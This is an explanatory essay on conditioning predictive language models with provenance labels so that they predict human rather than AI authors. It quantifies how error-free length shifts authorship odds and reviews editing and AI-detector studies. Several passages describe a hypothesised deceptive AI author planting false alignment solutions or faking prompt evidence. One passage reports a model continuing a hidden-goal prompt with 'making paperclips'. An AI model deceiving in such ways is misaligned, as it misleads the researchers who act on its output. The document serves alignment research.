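# Edited, peer-reviewed and machine-checked human work as a source of error-free text from AI predictors

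## Why it matters whom a text predictor takes the author to be

In pre-training, a large language model learns to predict text. It receives the opening of a document, such as a news article, a file of computer code or an argument on a web forum, and each round of training adjusts it slightly to give a higher probability to the words that came next. A model with only this training is called a base model. Chat assistants begin as base models, and further training then shapes how they answer.

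Predicting text well takes some knowledge of whatever produced it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a predictor needs to know how to multiply multi-digit numbers to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and needs a model of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches.

Someone who wants good work from a base model can supply the opening of a document by an excellent author and let the model predict the rest. But the user controls only the words of the opening, and the prediction depends on who probably wrote them. For work above a certain quality, the most likely author may be an AI rather than an excellent human, and it is not obviously safe to read and act on whatever an AI would have written.

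### Predictors, conditioning and back inference

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) worked through this difficulty at length in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They assume that a capable language model is a predictor, which forecasts what text would appear in the world given the preceding text. They also list alternatives, such as the model being a loose collection of heuristics or an agent that hides its aims.

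Hubinger and colleagues describe a predictor as forecasting the output of a kind of camera. For a language model, the camera is the whole procedure that turns events into training data. People write about some events online, and a program collects the pages, filters them and cuts them into the short units that the model reads. A predictor has to represent both the events and the procedure to some extent, since both affect the text. The researchers doubt that modelling one author at a time would be enough, at least for larger models, because what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings. They expect a predictor to represent the near surroundings in some detail and the remote ones roughly. For a published article, the near surroundings presumably include its editor.

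Conditioning means giving a predictor a prompt, a label or some fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) so that it predicts only texts consistent with it. A prompt is the simplest case: the model predicts what would come next if exactly these words had turned up in its training data. In symbols, let $c$ be the text that the user supplies, $x$ the continuation, and $h$ the hidden circumstances, such as who was writing, when, and with whose help. Then

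$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_h p(x \mid h, c)\, p(h \mid c).$$

The factor $p(h \mid c)$ is the probability of each set of circumstances given the text. Finding it means working out what author and circumstances most likely produced the text, a process Hubinger and colleagues call back inference.

The inference can run backwards in time. If somebody digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly in the ground yesterday. The inference also depends on what information the model already has, which makes it hard to steer. Suppose the supplied text reports that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he moved to be near his family. A model whose training data showed that he grew up in the Bay Area might instead infer that there had been an earthquake, and its continuation would have little in common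 with the first model's.

When the paper appeared in instalments on an online forum, a reader objected that its picture of a model as a network of hidden states, with inference running back through them, was an extremely strong claim and probably false. A reply on the paper's behalf conceded that a real model probably implements neither such a network nor literal back inference, and described both as ways to think about how a predictor might work. The reader then explained that they had been unsure how much the paper meant to rely on back inference.

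Everything below depends on a model's output varying with the probable author *as if* something had inferred who that was, whatever the mechanism. Experiments with labelled text can test this claim about behaviour. The claim may not cover every model. Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible that many fine-tuned models still behave as predictors, but they are unsure whether the framework is the best one for models trained on human ratings of their answers. Marks and colleagues defend a related view of today's assistants, that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them. Anthropic, the AI company where they did the work, is confident that this is an important part of how current assistants behave. It is less sure that the account is complete, or that it will still hold as the later stages of training grow longer and more intensive.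 The argument about authors is therefore strongest for base models and lightly fine-tuned ones.

### A label is an observation

A user who wants peer-reviewed mathematics would like to condition the predictor on competent referees having checked the paper. No prompt can do that. A prompt can only include signs of review, such as a page with a journal's name on it or the words "peer-reviewed", and these could appear in the predictor's data whether or not any referee read the paper.

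Hubinger and colleagues explain the difference with a thought experiment from earlier work by Paul Christiano and others. A camera is pointed at a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens, the camera shows the same picture as it would if the diamond were still there. A model that predicts the camera's picture makes the same prediction in both cases, so conditioning on a picture of a diamond doesn't rule out the theft. They call this an observation conditional, meaning a condition on what can be seen rather than on what is true. Users can't condition on the facts directly, so they have to condition on observations that make those facts likely.

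One of their own trials shows why this matters. They gave a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), and the model wrote that unfortunately there was no single solution. They then put the words "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, ARC being a research group that works on alignment, and the model wrote a confident introduction to a report that "presents a full solution". The passage they print doesn't contain one. Two samples from one model are thin evidence, but they illustrate a risk. A document with a respected group's name on it is more likely to claim success, and the name may have led the model to claim a solution without helping it produce one.

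Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations until the unwanted explanations become far-fetched. Their example is a definitive textbook on alignment, which could easily be an April Fools' joke. One can condition on the textbook still being online on several different days and not having been posted on April 1st. One can also add detailed technical analysis from other sources, coverage by reliable news outlets, and cryptographically signed statements from researchers that the solution is valid. Alternatively, developers can tag every training document with its true date and web address. A prompt can then specify that an article is at a newspaper's own address, which is much stronger evidence than the newspaper's name in a headline. They add that developers should commit to keeping these tags accurate in training, since a model trained on mislabelled documents may learn to discount them.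 Even so, a tag is still an observation that someone could have faked.

Journal names, web addresses and passed proof checks are provenance labels, visible marks of where a text came from or what somebody did to it. If they work, they work as observation conditionals.

### The worry about AI authors

With that in place, the danger that Hubinger and colleagues describe goes in steps.

1. A user conditions on a text that is very good, better than people usually manage.
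2. The better the text, the higher the probability that an AI wrote it, once there are AIs that could have.
3. That AI may be misaligned, which is to say that it may have aims its makers did not intend and would not like.
4. The predictor then produces its best approximation of what such an AI would write, and people read it and perhaps act on it.

They illustrate the second step with chess. In 1990, the most likely explanation for an exceptionally strong game was a pair of exceptional human players. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly involved a machine. The moves could be identical in both years, but the population of possible authors had changed, so the same quality of play was evidence of a different kind of author.

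They argue that text, too, is increasingly likely to come from an AI, for two reasons. AI systems write a growing share of what is online, which raises the starting probability that any given page is theirs. And as the systems improve, high quality becomes evidence that an AI wrote the text. They include a sample article on the future of AI, written by another GPT-3.5 model, that ends by crediting "an AI writer", though they note that the model's fine-tuning may have led it to say this. How fast the probability shifts with length and quality can be calculated, but the result depends a good deal on the assumptions.

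The third step, which people new to the subject tend to resist, is that the AI author may be malign. A predictor spreads its probability over the AIs that might exist, and some of those would have reason to deceive. The training data need not contain a real example of a malign AI, as long as the idea of one is available and the request is for something humans were unlikely to produce unaided. Hubinger and colleagues, who make this argument, give the example of a complete solution to alignment appearing within a year. Humans are very unlikely to find one that fast. A deceptive AI planting a false solution is also unlikely, and the predictor has to weigh the two probabilities against each other.

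Marks and colleagues give some evidence about what sort of character a model fills in when the character is an AI. They began the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's assistants, with words about taking care not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", the stock goal of the rogue AI in takeover stories. They find it extremely implausible that any part of the model's later training rewarded that goal, and conclude that it came from the AI characters in the pre-training text. Because the opening words almost required a villain, the example is little evidence of how often one appears unprompted. They also cite a stronger result from Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding more descriptions of malign AI behaviour to the pre-training data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of benign behaviour made it behave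 better. Both results concern assistants speaking for themselves. They don't establish whether the same characters influence a model's prediction of an unnamed AI that wrote a research paper, though it would be odd if those characters had no influence at all.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a modest model can do serious harm by imitating a genius, which answers a natural objection to the fourth step. Their example is an alignment researcher of ordinary ability who does his best, all day, to act exactly as a malign superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person, with harmful aims) would act in his place. His advice would be unsafe to take even though he is only human, and several hundred of him could be a serious threat. The analogy seems right as far as it goes, but the harm depends on how people use the output. A second-rate manipulator can probably slip a bad recommendation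 into a research plan, but would find it much harder to slip an error into a multiplication.

The main concern is circularity. Predicting a world with AIs in it is fairly safe only if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist, so the method would work only in cases where things were going to turn out well anyway. To be useful, it needs a way to get strong work out of a predictor while keeping the probable author human.

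### Asking for the work of people who check each other

Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to keep a predictor from taking the author to be an AI. Developers could train only on text from before strong AI, which gives up a lot of data. They could remove AI-written text from the training set, which works only if almost none of it remains. A user could condition the predictor on a catastrophe that has stopped chip manufacturing, but such an improbable condition makes a hidden AI look like a better explanation for everything that follows.

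Their most modest suggestion is to ask for less, keeping to work that people could have done. Careful conditioning might raise that limit from what a median person could do to what "any conceivable human or group of humans" could do. They think a predictor asked for anything beyond that would almost certainly take the author to be an AI.

Groups that check their work produce text with fewer errors than their individual members would. A lone novelist rarely delivers four hundred pages without a misspelling, but a publishing house routinely gets much closer to that by sending the manuscript to a copyeditor and then a proofreader. Journals that send papers to referees, software teams that review each other's code, and mathematicians who have a computer check every step of a proof also reduce errors, though their procedures differ and some work far better than others. The finished text usually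 carries some visible sign that it was checked.

This suggests asking a predictor for very clean work by labelling the text as written by people and corrected by other people until the errors were gone. Without further information, an AI author is one possible explanation for a text with suspiciously few errors, and the label provides another. If the label is believable, and the institution behind it really does produce text that clean, the predictor can meet the request while still predicting human work. Hubinger and colleagues recommend outside analysis and signed endorsements for a related purpose, telling real research from parody. Here the same marks would also explain the text's quality. They would explain it poorly if the institutions leave more errors than the request allows, or if AI-written work passes through the same institutions and gets the same marks.

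Hubinger and colleagues are unimpressed by formal proof as a way to make a possibly malign AI's output safe. In the use they discuss, one accepts that the predicted author may be such an AI, demands its output as a machine-checkable proof, and relies on the check to keep the output harmless. They object that people know how to verify almost none of the things they would want from a powerful AI, and that the checking mechanism would probably have weaknesses, above all if a person ever reads the output. In the proposal about human institutions, the passed check instead serves as evidence about who wrote the text. Their objection still has some force there, since a check that covers very little can't explain much of the text's quality either.

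From here on, a text is "error-free" if it contains no errors of a stated kind, such as misspellings, invalid steps in an argument, or a program's failures to meet its specification (the formal statement of what it is meant to do) on some inputs. Freedom from one kind of error implies very little about the others. An article with perfect spelling can be based on a serious mistake, and a program can fully meet a specification that is itself wrong.

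What the absence of errors suggests about the author also depends on the kind of error. Few readers would suspect a machine because a printed page had no misspellings, but a very long and intricate argument without a single mistake would be more unusual for a person to produce. The errors that remain can also suggest who or what wrote the text. Marks and colleagues mention language models with advanced mathematical abilities that still state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. A mathematician who found that statement in an otherwise expert paper could reasonably guess that a language model had written it. Anyone requesting error-free work therefore has to name the kind of error, then find an institution known to remove errors of that kind.

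## How much an error-free text says about its author

Counting small features of a text is an old way to work out who wrote it, and the same arithmetic applies to errors. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) counted ordinary words in twelve of the Federalist papers, anonymous political essays from 1787 and 1788 that historians had variously credited to Alexander Hamilton and James Madison. Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every thousand words, and Madison about once in every six thousand. At those rates, a 2,000-word essay is nearly 300 times likelier to contain no "upon" if Madison wrote it. Similarly, a long text without a single misspelling probably comes from whichever author misspells less, unless the other author was far likelier to have written it to begin with.

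### The odds and the crossover length

Take one kind of error, such as misspellings. Suppose that these errors fall independently of one another, at an average of $h$ per page in human text and $a$ per page in AI text. By the Poisson law, the usual model for rare independent events, a human text of $L$ pages has no errors with probability $e^{-hL}$, and an AI text has none with probability $e^{-aL}$. Let $O$ be the odds that the author is human before anyone looks for errors, given everything else about the text. Multiplying these odds by the ratio of the two probabilities gives

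$$\text{odds of human to AI} = O\,e^{-(h-a)L}.$$

The odds reach 1 to 1 at the crossover length,

$$L^* = \frac{\ln O}{h-a}.$$

Beyond that length, an error-free text is more probably an AI's.

The numbers in this example are invented, and measured error rates vary widely between institutions and kinds of error. Suppose there are 1,000 human texts for every AI text ($O = 1{,}000$), and people make one error in 20 pages ($h = 0.05$) while AIs make one in 200 ($a = 0.005$). The crossover length is then 6.91 divided by 0.045, or about 153 pages.

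To see why, suppose there are a million human texts and a thousand AI texts, all of that length. About one in 2,150 of the human texts and nearly half of the AI texts have no errors, which leaves 464 of each. An error-free text picked at random is therefore equally likely to be human or AI.

Mosteller and Wallace's formula also covers texts that contain the counted feature. Each error multiplies the odds by $h/a$, which is 10 in this example. One misspelling cancels the effect of about 51 clean pages, and three misspellings in a 153-page text would return the odds to the original 1,000 to 1.

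All this assumes that AIs make fewer errors of the chosen kind than people do. If they make more, a clean text is evidence of a human author. The assumption is most plausible for surface errors. *Who Wrote This?* (2024) uses grammatical errors as a signal for telling human text from machine text, although a language model counted them. For program errors, the assumption was much less plausible until recently. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) had seven models complete code of a kind that programmers had gotten wrong before, and they produced about as many buggy completions (149 on average) as correct ones (151). Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones write better code. In any case, the relevant $a$ is that of the AI the predictor takes to be the author, which may be much more capable than the predictor.

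### What a label adds, and what a lower error rate adds

Suppose the text carries a provenance label that is 100 times as likely to appear on human work as on AI work. The label raises $O$ from 1,000 to 100,000. The crossover length depends on the logarithm of $O$, which rises only from 6.9 to 11.5, so the crossover moves from 153 pages to about 256. A second, independent label of equal strength would add another 102 pages.

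If there is no label, but editing halves the human error rate to 0.025 and the AI rate stays the same, the crossover moves to about 345 pages. At the original error rate, a label would have to be about 5,600 times more likely on human work than on AI work to move the crossover that far. The crossover length grows without bound as the human error rate $h$ approaches the AI rate $a$.

Labels help logarithmically, and lower error rates help far more. A journal's name or a publisher's imprint may both make a human author more likely and pick out a set of human texts in which errors are rarer. The second effect is worth more, and an institution can only produce it by actually removing errors. If a respected mark appears on texts that are as faulty as any others, it adds only the hundred pages or so that come from making a human author more likely.

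AI-written text may go through the same editing, which would make the label less distinctive of human work, but the editing would still be useful. If a check catches nine in ten errors, whether a human or an AI made them, both error rates and the gap between them fall to a tenth, and the crossover moves from 153 pages to about 1,535.

There is also a limit to how much labels can help. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a predictor should assign some probability to a very capable AI already existing somewhere, and that such an AI could fake any observation a user might put in a prompt. Suppose the odds that a human rather than such an AI wrote the text start at a million to one, and that the AI makes no errors and always fakes the label. No label can then improve on those odds. With $h = 0.05$, the crossover comes at about 276 pages at most, however many labels the text carries. Halving the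 human error rate doubles this limit.

### When some authors are much more careful than others

The calculation so far gives every human text the same error rate, which is plainly false. A careful author with a good copyeditor may leave a tenth as many misspellings as the average. Let the human rate vary from text to text, then, and suppose it follows an exponential distribution with mean $\mu = 0.05$, so that low rates are common and high ones progressively rarer. Averaging over all the rates, the chance that a human text has no errors is

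$$\int_0^\infty e^{-hL}\,\frac{1}{\mu}\,e^{-h/\mu}\,dh = \frac{1}{1+\mu L}.$$

This falls much more slowly than $e^{-\mu L}$. We assume for simplicity that the AI makes no errors. If all humans have the same error rate of 0.05, the crossover is at about 138 pages. If their rates vary but have the same average, it is at $(O-1)/\mu$, which is 19,980 pages.

The difference comes from the minority of unusually careful writers. Someone with an average error rate would very rarely write 138 pages without an error, so a human who did was probably one of that minority. Seeing those pages lowers the expected error rate of a human author from one error in 20 pages to about one in 158. A predictor can then explain the clean text by inferring a more careful human, which weakens the case for an AI author.

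How far the crossover moves depends on how much human error rates vary. The exponential distribution is one of the gamma distributions, which can have any spread. The following results assume the same mean rate, the same starting odds and an AI that makes no errors.

| Standard deviation of human error rates, as a share of the mean | Crossover length in pages |
|---|---|
| 0% (every text has the same rate) | 138 |
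| 50% | 370 |
| 71% | 1,225 |
| 100% (exponential) | 19,980 |

The last figure isn't reliable as a forecast, because the human authors who remain candidates at that length average about one error in 20,000 pages, and it's doubtful that anyone has ever written with so few errors. The table does show that the answer depends mostly on the cleanest human texts, and very little can be learned about those from the average error rate.

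The result also depends on the error rate assumed for the AI. If that rate is fixed at 0.005 instead of zero while human rates follow the exponential distribution, there is no crossover. The odds fall to about 246 to 1 at 180 pages and then start to rise, because some human authors make fewer errors than the AI and are more likely to write a long text without any. If AI rates also vary exponentially, the odds never fall below 100 to 1.

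Mosteller and Wallace found the same sensitivity in real data. They did their analysis twice, once with each author's rate for a word fixed and once with the rate varying between pieces of writing according to a gamma distribution. For one of Hamilton's essays outside the Federalist, switching from varying to fixed rates more than doubled the logarithm of the odds, a factor of 22,000 in the odds. They concluded that this choice mattered enormously, while their prior assumptions about the typical rates mattered little. They also warned against taking their largest odds at face value, because the model left out possibilities such as Madison heavily revising an essay that Hamilton wrote. They thought that even thousands to one might be a bit extreme once such possibilities were allowed for. A comparable case is an AI's draft that a person has heavily revised.

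*Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) provides loose evidence that human texts vary more than machine-written ones. On its measure of distance between texts, human texts have a spread of 0.47 and model-written texts 0.30. But it compares texts in general, not their error counts, so it supports the direction of the adjustment without showing that the exponential distribution is even roughly right.

### A check that rejects every flawed text

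In the extreme case, a checker rejects every text with errors of the stated kind, and only texts that pass get the label. All labelled texts, whether human or AI, are then free of those errors, so a reader who has seen the label learns nothing more about the author from the absence of such errors. In the formula, $h$ and $a$ are both zero among labelled texts, and the crossover length is infinite.

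However, this doesn't make the author human. The evidence is now that the text passed the check, rather than that it has no errors. The odds therefore depend entirely on how often humans and AIs get texts through, which varies with the text's length and difficulty. Suppose each author submits once and never revises. A human text then passes with probability $e^{-hL}$ and an AI text with probability $e^{-aL}$, so among the texts that pass, the odds are $O\,e^{-(h-a)L}$, exactly as before. With the original invented numbers, a 300-page text that passed would be about 730 times more likely to be an AI's.

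A perfect check is much more helpful to people trying to produce error-free text when they can learn what was wrong, repair it and submit again. Their chance of eventually passing then no longer has to fall exponentially with length. If one human project in ten eventually gets its 300 pages through, and every AI project does, odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of a human author fall only to 100 to 1. But if no group of people has ever finished anything a tenth as long or as hard, the text's existence points to an AI, and the checker's approval does nothing to offset that. Errors of kinds the checker doesn't test for also remain evidence in the ordinary way.

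### Why a faithful predictor leaves the errors in

A reader who finds an error-free text can work out who probably wrote it. A user who wants a predictor to write one has a further problem, and it is the central one for the whole approach. If the predictor has learned what edited human text looks like, it will predict text with the errors that editors leave. At 0.05 errors a page, a faithful prediction of a 300-page human book contains about fifteen of them, and the chance that it contains none is about one in three million. A predictor that always produced clean pages under that label would be predicting badly. (A weak predictor will add errors of its own to the human ones.)

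*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in a small controlled setting. The researchers invented a world of fictional people and places and a set of simulated experts, each of whom knew a fixed fraction of the facts and had random false beliefs in place of the rest. They then trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, on paragraphs by these experts. At a sampling temperature of 1, which means drawing each word with the probability the model gives it, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts, because it had learned their errors along with their knowledge.

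Evidence from real code is mixed. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to bugs that programmers had once made in the same places. However, an exact match may come from a model having memorized a particular file, and needn't show that it has learned how often programmers make mistakes in general. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) gives a contrary example, in which a model caused an error by adding a feature that nobody had asked for, something a human developer would rarely do. Models of that period seem to have reproduced some human errors and added others of their own.

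Error-free output therefore needs a condition beyond the label, and that condition changes the odds that the author is human. Suppose the condition is stated directly: the prompt contains a believable statement that all 300 pages of a book are free of misspellings, and nothing else that would explain it. With the fixed rates used above, the odds move from 1,000 to 1 in favour of a human to about 730 to 1 in favour of an AI before the predictor has produced a word. The shift is smaller if the prompt also describes a checking process that people could have used to reach that standard, which is the reason for including a human institution.

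A user could instead lower the sampling temperature, which makes the model favour its most probable words. In the same experiments, Abreu and colleagues trained a model on 100 experts who each knew only a fifth of the facts. Always taking the model's most probable answer gave over 80% accuracy, because the experts' correct answers agreed while their errors were scattered. *Transcendence* (2024) considers a simpler case, with one expert who answers correctly except for a fixed chance of answering at random. It proves that a model that has learned to predict this expert outperforms the expert at a low enough temperature.

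Lowering the temperature has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, it removes errors that vary between authors, but Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions, and a majority vote does not remove those. The errors left after professional checking are probably disproportionately shared ones, since an author, an editor and a proofreader all missed them. Second, the predictor continues from its own output, which has fewer errors than would be expected of human text. Although the user has put no claim about errors in the prompt, the output will gradually have the same effect as such a claim.

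Demanding success can also change what the predictor writes about. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a card game as an example. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first move wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. If players choose at random, most who open with a diamond later pick a heart and lose, so two thirds of the winning games begin with a heart. A model trained on these players and asked to predict a winning game therefore opens with a heart two times out of three, although three diamonds is the better strategy. Similarly, a predictor asked for a flawless proof may avoid the intricate argument that human authors usually get wrong and predict an easier one, which could be both error-free and human but less useful to the user.

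### How the odds move as the text grows

If the user doesn't say at the start that the text is error-free, the odds of a human author to an AI author fall gradually as error-free pages accumulate. At the fixed rates of 0.05 and 0.005, each error-free page lowers the odds by about 4.4%, so they halve roughly every 15 pages. The table gives the odds after a given number of error-free pages.

| Clean pages so far | Fixed rates, no label | Fixed rates, label 100 times likelier on human work | Exponentially varying human rates, AI that makes no errors, no label |
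|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 105 | 10,540 | 286 |
| 100 | 11 | 1,111 | 167 |
| 150 | 1.2 | 117 | 118 |
| 200 | 0.12 | 12 | 91 |
| 250 | 0.013 | 1.3 | 74 |
| 300 | 0.0014 | 0.14 | 63 |

The odds in the first column change rather suddenly when expressed as probabilities. The probability of an AI author is about 1% after 50 error-free pages, 8% after 100, 46% after 150 and 89% after 200. A user could easily find no sign of an AI author in the first hundred pages and still be reading an AI's work in the second hundred.

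This drift appears when something suppresses the misspellings, not under ordinary sampling. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) explains that extending a text with samples from an exact Bayesian predictor's own forecast must leave its later forecasts unchanged on average. Here, a clean page slightly lowers the odds that the author is human and an occasional misspelling raises them tenfold, so the average probability of a human author stays the same. Real language models may not have this property exactly, but it is still the right baseline for judging the effect of an added condition.

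Generated pages aren't evidence about any author, since no author wrote them, but a model treats them as evidence anyway. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with an example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and a model learns from an expert who always knew which box to open. The model doesn't know, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because every box the expert opened contained it. The correct probability is one half, but the model has mistaken its own choice for the expert's.

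Douglas and colleagues describe the same mistake about authorship. A model with an uncertain prediction of who wrote a research paper outputs "Maxwell", takes that output as part of the text, and continues as though Maxwell were established as the author. Ortega and colleagues add that choosing a goal is also an action, so conditioning on it gives the model false information about hidden causes. This applies to asking for an error-free text, because the request conditions the model on a chosen goal.

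Hubinger and colleagues report one informal observation that fits. GPT-3.5 credited "an AI writer" when they placed the words "This article was written by" at the end of an article it had generated, but supplied the name Sophia when they placed those words at the beginning. The model may have come to treat its own prose as an AI's. Alternatively, they say, a credit line at the end of an article may be more common when the author is an AI.

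Much better measurements exist for a related kind of inference. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small assistant model, up to 128 questions with answers that fitted a particular persona, such as a psychopathic one. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. The log odds were well described by

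$$b + a'm + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $b$ is the model's initial leaning, and $m$ is the strength of a direct adjustment to the model's internal activity (with $a'$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ fitted to the data). The direct adjustment shifts the log odds by a constant, just as a label does in the formula for authors. The fitted equation also predicted how many examples it would take for the persona to become the likelier one, and these predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones.

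The main difference from the formula for authors is the exponent. In these experiments, evidence grew less than proportionally with the number of examples, as it also does when human error rates vary. If a predictor discounts clean pages similarly, crossovers come later and labels have a larger effect on when they come. With $\alpha$ at one half, for instance, a label 100 times likelier on human work would multiply the crossover length by 2.8 instead of 1.7. But a persona's yes-or-no answers are very different from a book's error rate, so the fitted numbers should not be applied to books. The experiments make it more credible that a model's inference about who is speaking can change abruptly at a predictable point in a text.

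Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions eliminates the mistake about hidden causes, because the model learns what follows from its own actions rather than the expert's. But the model's output is AI-written text, and adding it to the training data makes the model expect AI authors more often. Retraining would therefore replace the faulty inference with good grounds for the same conclusion, that the author is an AI.

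Keeping each text short avoids that trade-off. Hubinger and colleagues warn against feeding the output of one run into the next, which compounds the improbability, and suggest splitting the work into separate runs that each start from something plausible. With the fixed rates and no label, a clean 50-page text still has odds of 105 to 1 in favour of a human author, while 500 clean pages from a single run have odds of about six million to one against a human author. However, if each short run has an independent probability of $1/106$ of predicting an AI author, a user who makes 106 of them should expect one to do so.

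## Professionally edited manuscripts

The error rates in the calculations so far were invented. Publishers pay copyeditors and proofreaders to reduce the real rates, at least for spelling, grammar and references, and a few studies have measured how many errors get past them. In newspapers, the rate is far higher than one error in 20 pages.

### What copyeditors change and what proofreaders miss

A copyeditor corrects the author's manuscript before typesetting. A proofreader then checks the typeset pages for remaining mistakes and layout problems. According to the *FAQs* of CIEP, a British professional body for editors, this second check is now often "blind", meaning that the proofreader works without seeing the edited version.

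Copyeditors mostly make minor changes. *Author's version vs. publisher's version* (Wates and Campbell, 2007) compared the manuscripts of 189 articles from 23 journals with the published versions. It was an informal study for Blackwell Publishing, which had an interest in finding its own editing worthwhile. According to the breakdown in The Scholarly Kitchen's *copyediting and open access repositories* (2011), 42.7% of the changes dealt with incorrect or missing references, 34.5% with typographical, grammatical or stylistic points, and 13.6% with missing data. Another 5.5% altered the meaning of the text, and none materially altered an article's conclusions. Copyediting is therefore some evidence that a paper's spelling and references are correct, but almost no evidence that its claims are.

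Publication in a journal doesn't even guarantee copyediting. The Scholarly Kitchen also describes a study in which David Goodman and others compared 24 manuscripts with their published versions. Some pairs were identical, so the publisher had apparently not edited those manuscripts at all.

These studies count the changes that editors made, but the residual error rate (the errors left after checking) depends on what they missed. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* found that participants corrected 76% of spelling errors, 63% of grammar errors and 39% of errors of meaning. Errors are more likely to survive proofreading when noticing them requires following the meaning of the passage.

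Paid proofreaders vary a great deal in how much they change and how accurately. Harwood (2018), in *What do proofreaders of student writing do to a master's essay?*, gave 14 of them the same weak essay by a student writing in a second language. They made between 113 and 472 changes in roughly 1,800 words. The range is partly due to different ideas of the job, since some rewrote arguments and others kept to the language. But some also introduced new errors while leaving the student's own in place. Harwood recounts an earlier, smaller study by Rebuck in which one proofreader made four changes, all wrong, and was generally positive about her work afterwards.

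*Man or machine* (Bick, Blom and colleagues, 2024) has the best count of errors in print. The researchers took about 100,000 words from seven Danish newspapers in 1999 and the same amount from 2019. Three language professionals and a rule-based program called DanProof each searched the texts for spelling and grammar errors, and the researchers settled disagreements with the official dictionary. They found 520 errors in the older texts and 230 in the newer ones, or 0.52% and 0.23% of words. The newspapers had most likely already used a spellchecker or a proofreader, though the researchers couldn't establish which.

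At 300 words to a page, the 2019 rate is about 0.7 errors a page, 14 times the rate invented for the earlier example. If that example's other assumptions stay the same, the crossover length falls from 153 pages to about 10. Counting only wrong or misplaced letters, which is what most people mean by a misspelling, gives a rate of 0.22 a page and a crossover of about 32 pages. Books are checked more slowly than a daily newspaper and probably have fewer errors, so for books these rates are probably too high and the crossover lengths too short. The rates are also averages, and the cleanest human texts matter more than the average.

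Adding proofreaders helps only to a limited extent because they tend to miss the same errors. Each of the three professionals found between 36% and 57% of the known errors, depending on the person and the year. If they had missed errors independently, all three would have found the same 6% or so of the 2019 errors, but they had 15% in common. Some errors are easy for everybody and others are hard for everybody, so a second reader partly repeats the work of the first. Together the three still missed 23.6% of the 2019 errors, which only the program caught. If the newspapers had hired all three for another reading and corrected everything they marked, at least one error per six pages or so would have remained, with a crossover at 44 pages.

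Grammatical errors became slightly rarer between 1999 and 2019, but their share of all errors rose from 10.5% to 18.9%. Bick and colleagues suggest that spellcheckers now remove most non-words but leave real words that are wrong in context. A predictor that has learned what recent edited text looks like should therefore produce few misspellings and somewhat more wrong endings and missing words.

### The same manuscripts before and after editing

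Professional editing removes errors, but it also makes the wording smoother and more conventional. A reader who associates smooth prose with AI might then find the edited text less human than the draft. If a predictor made the same association, it would assign a higher probability to an AI author after the edit.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) is the largest test of whether software makes this association. It uses 135,389 pairs of documents from 2018 to 2025, obtained from Wordvice, a company that edits academic English. Each pair is a draft by a non-native speaker and the same document after a native speaker edited it. Slightly over half were academic editing jobs, and more than a third were for admissions. The median document had 950 words and received 196 edits. Because the author and content are the same in both versions, any change in a detector's classification must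 come from the editing.

They ran 13 AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether an AI wrote a text, on both versions. The detectors belong to three families.

- Token-statistics detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable, so a high average counts as a sign of AI. GLTR and Log-rank are examples.
- Zero-shot detectors also rely on a language model's probabilities and need no labelled examples, but they make a more elaborate comparison. Fast-DetectGPT measures how the probability of the text compares with that of similar wordings. Binoculars compares the probabilities that two different models give to the same words.
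- Classifiers learn the difference from texts labelled as human or AI. MAGE learned from the output of many language models, and RADAR's developers trained it to withstand paraphrasing.

A false positive is a human text that a detector attributes to an AI. Counting false positives requires texts known to be human, which is hard to establish for anything recent. Park and colleagues therefore relied on the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and very few authors had used a language model to write a manuscript before then, so nearly every text in these pairs that a detector attributes to an AI is a false positive.

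| Detector | Family | Drafts flagged as AI | Edited versions flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Token statistics | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GLTR | Token statistics | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Zero-shot | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | Classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE | Classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |

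After the same edits, Fast-DetectGPT rated the text as more likely to be AI-generated and MAGE rated it as less likely, while Binoculars flagged almost nothing in either version. Scores generally shifted further in the same direction with more editing. On a scale from 0 to 1, MAGE's score fell by an average of 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth. However, the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's shifts.

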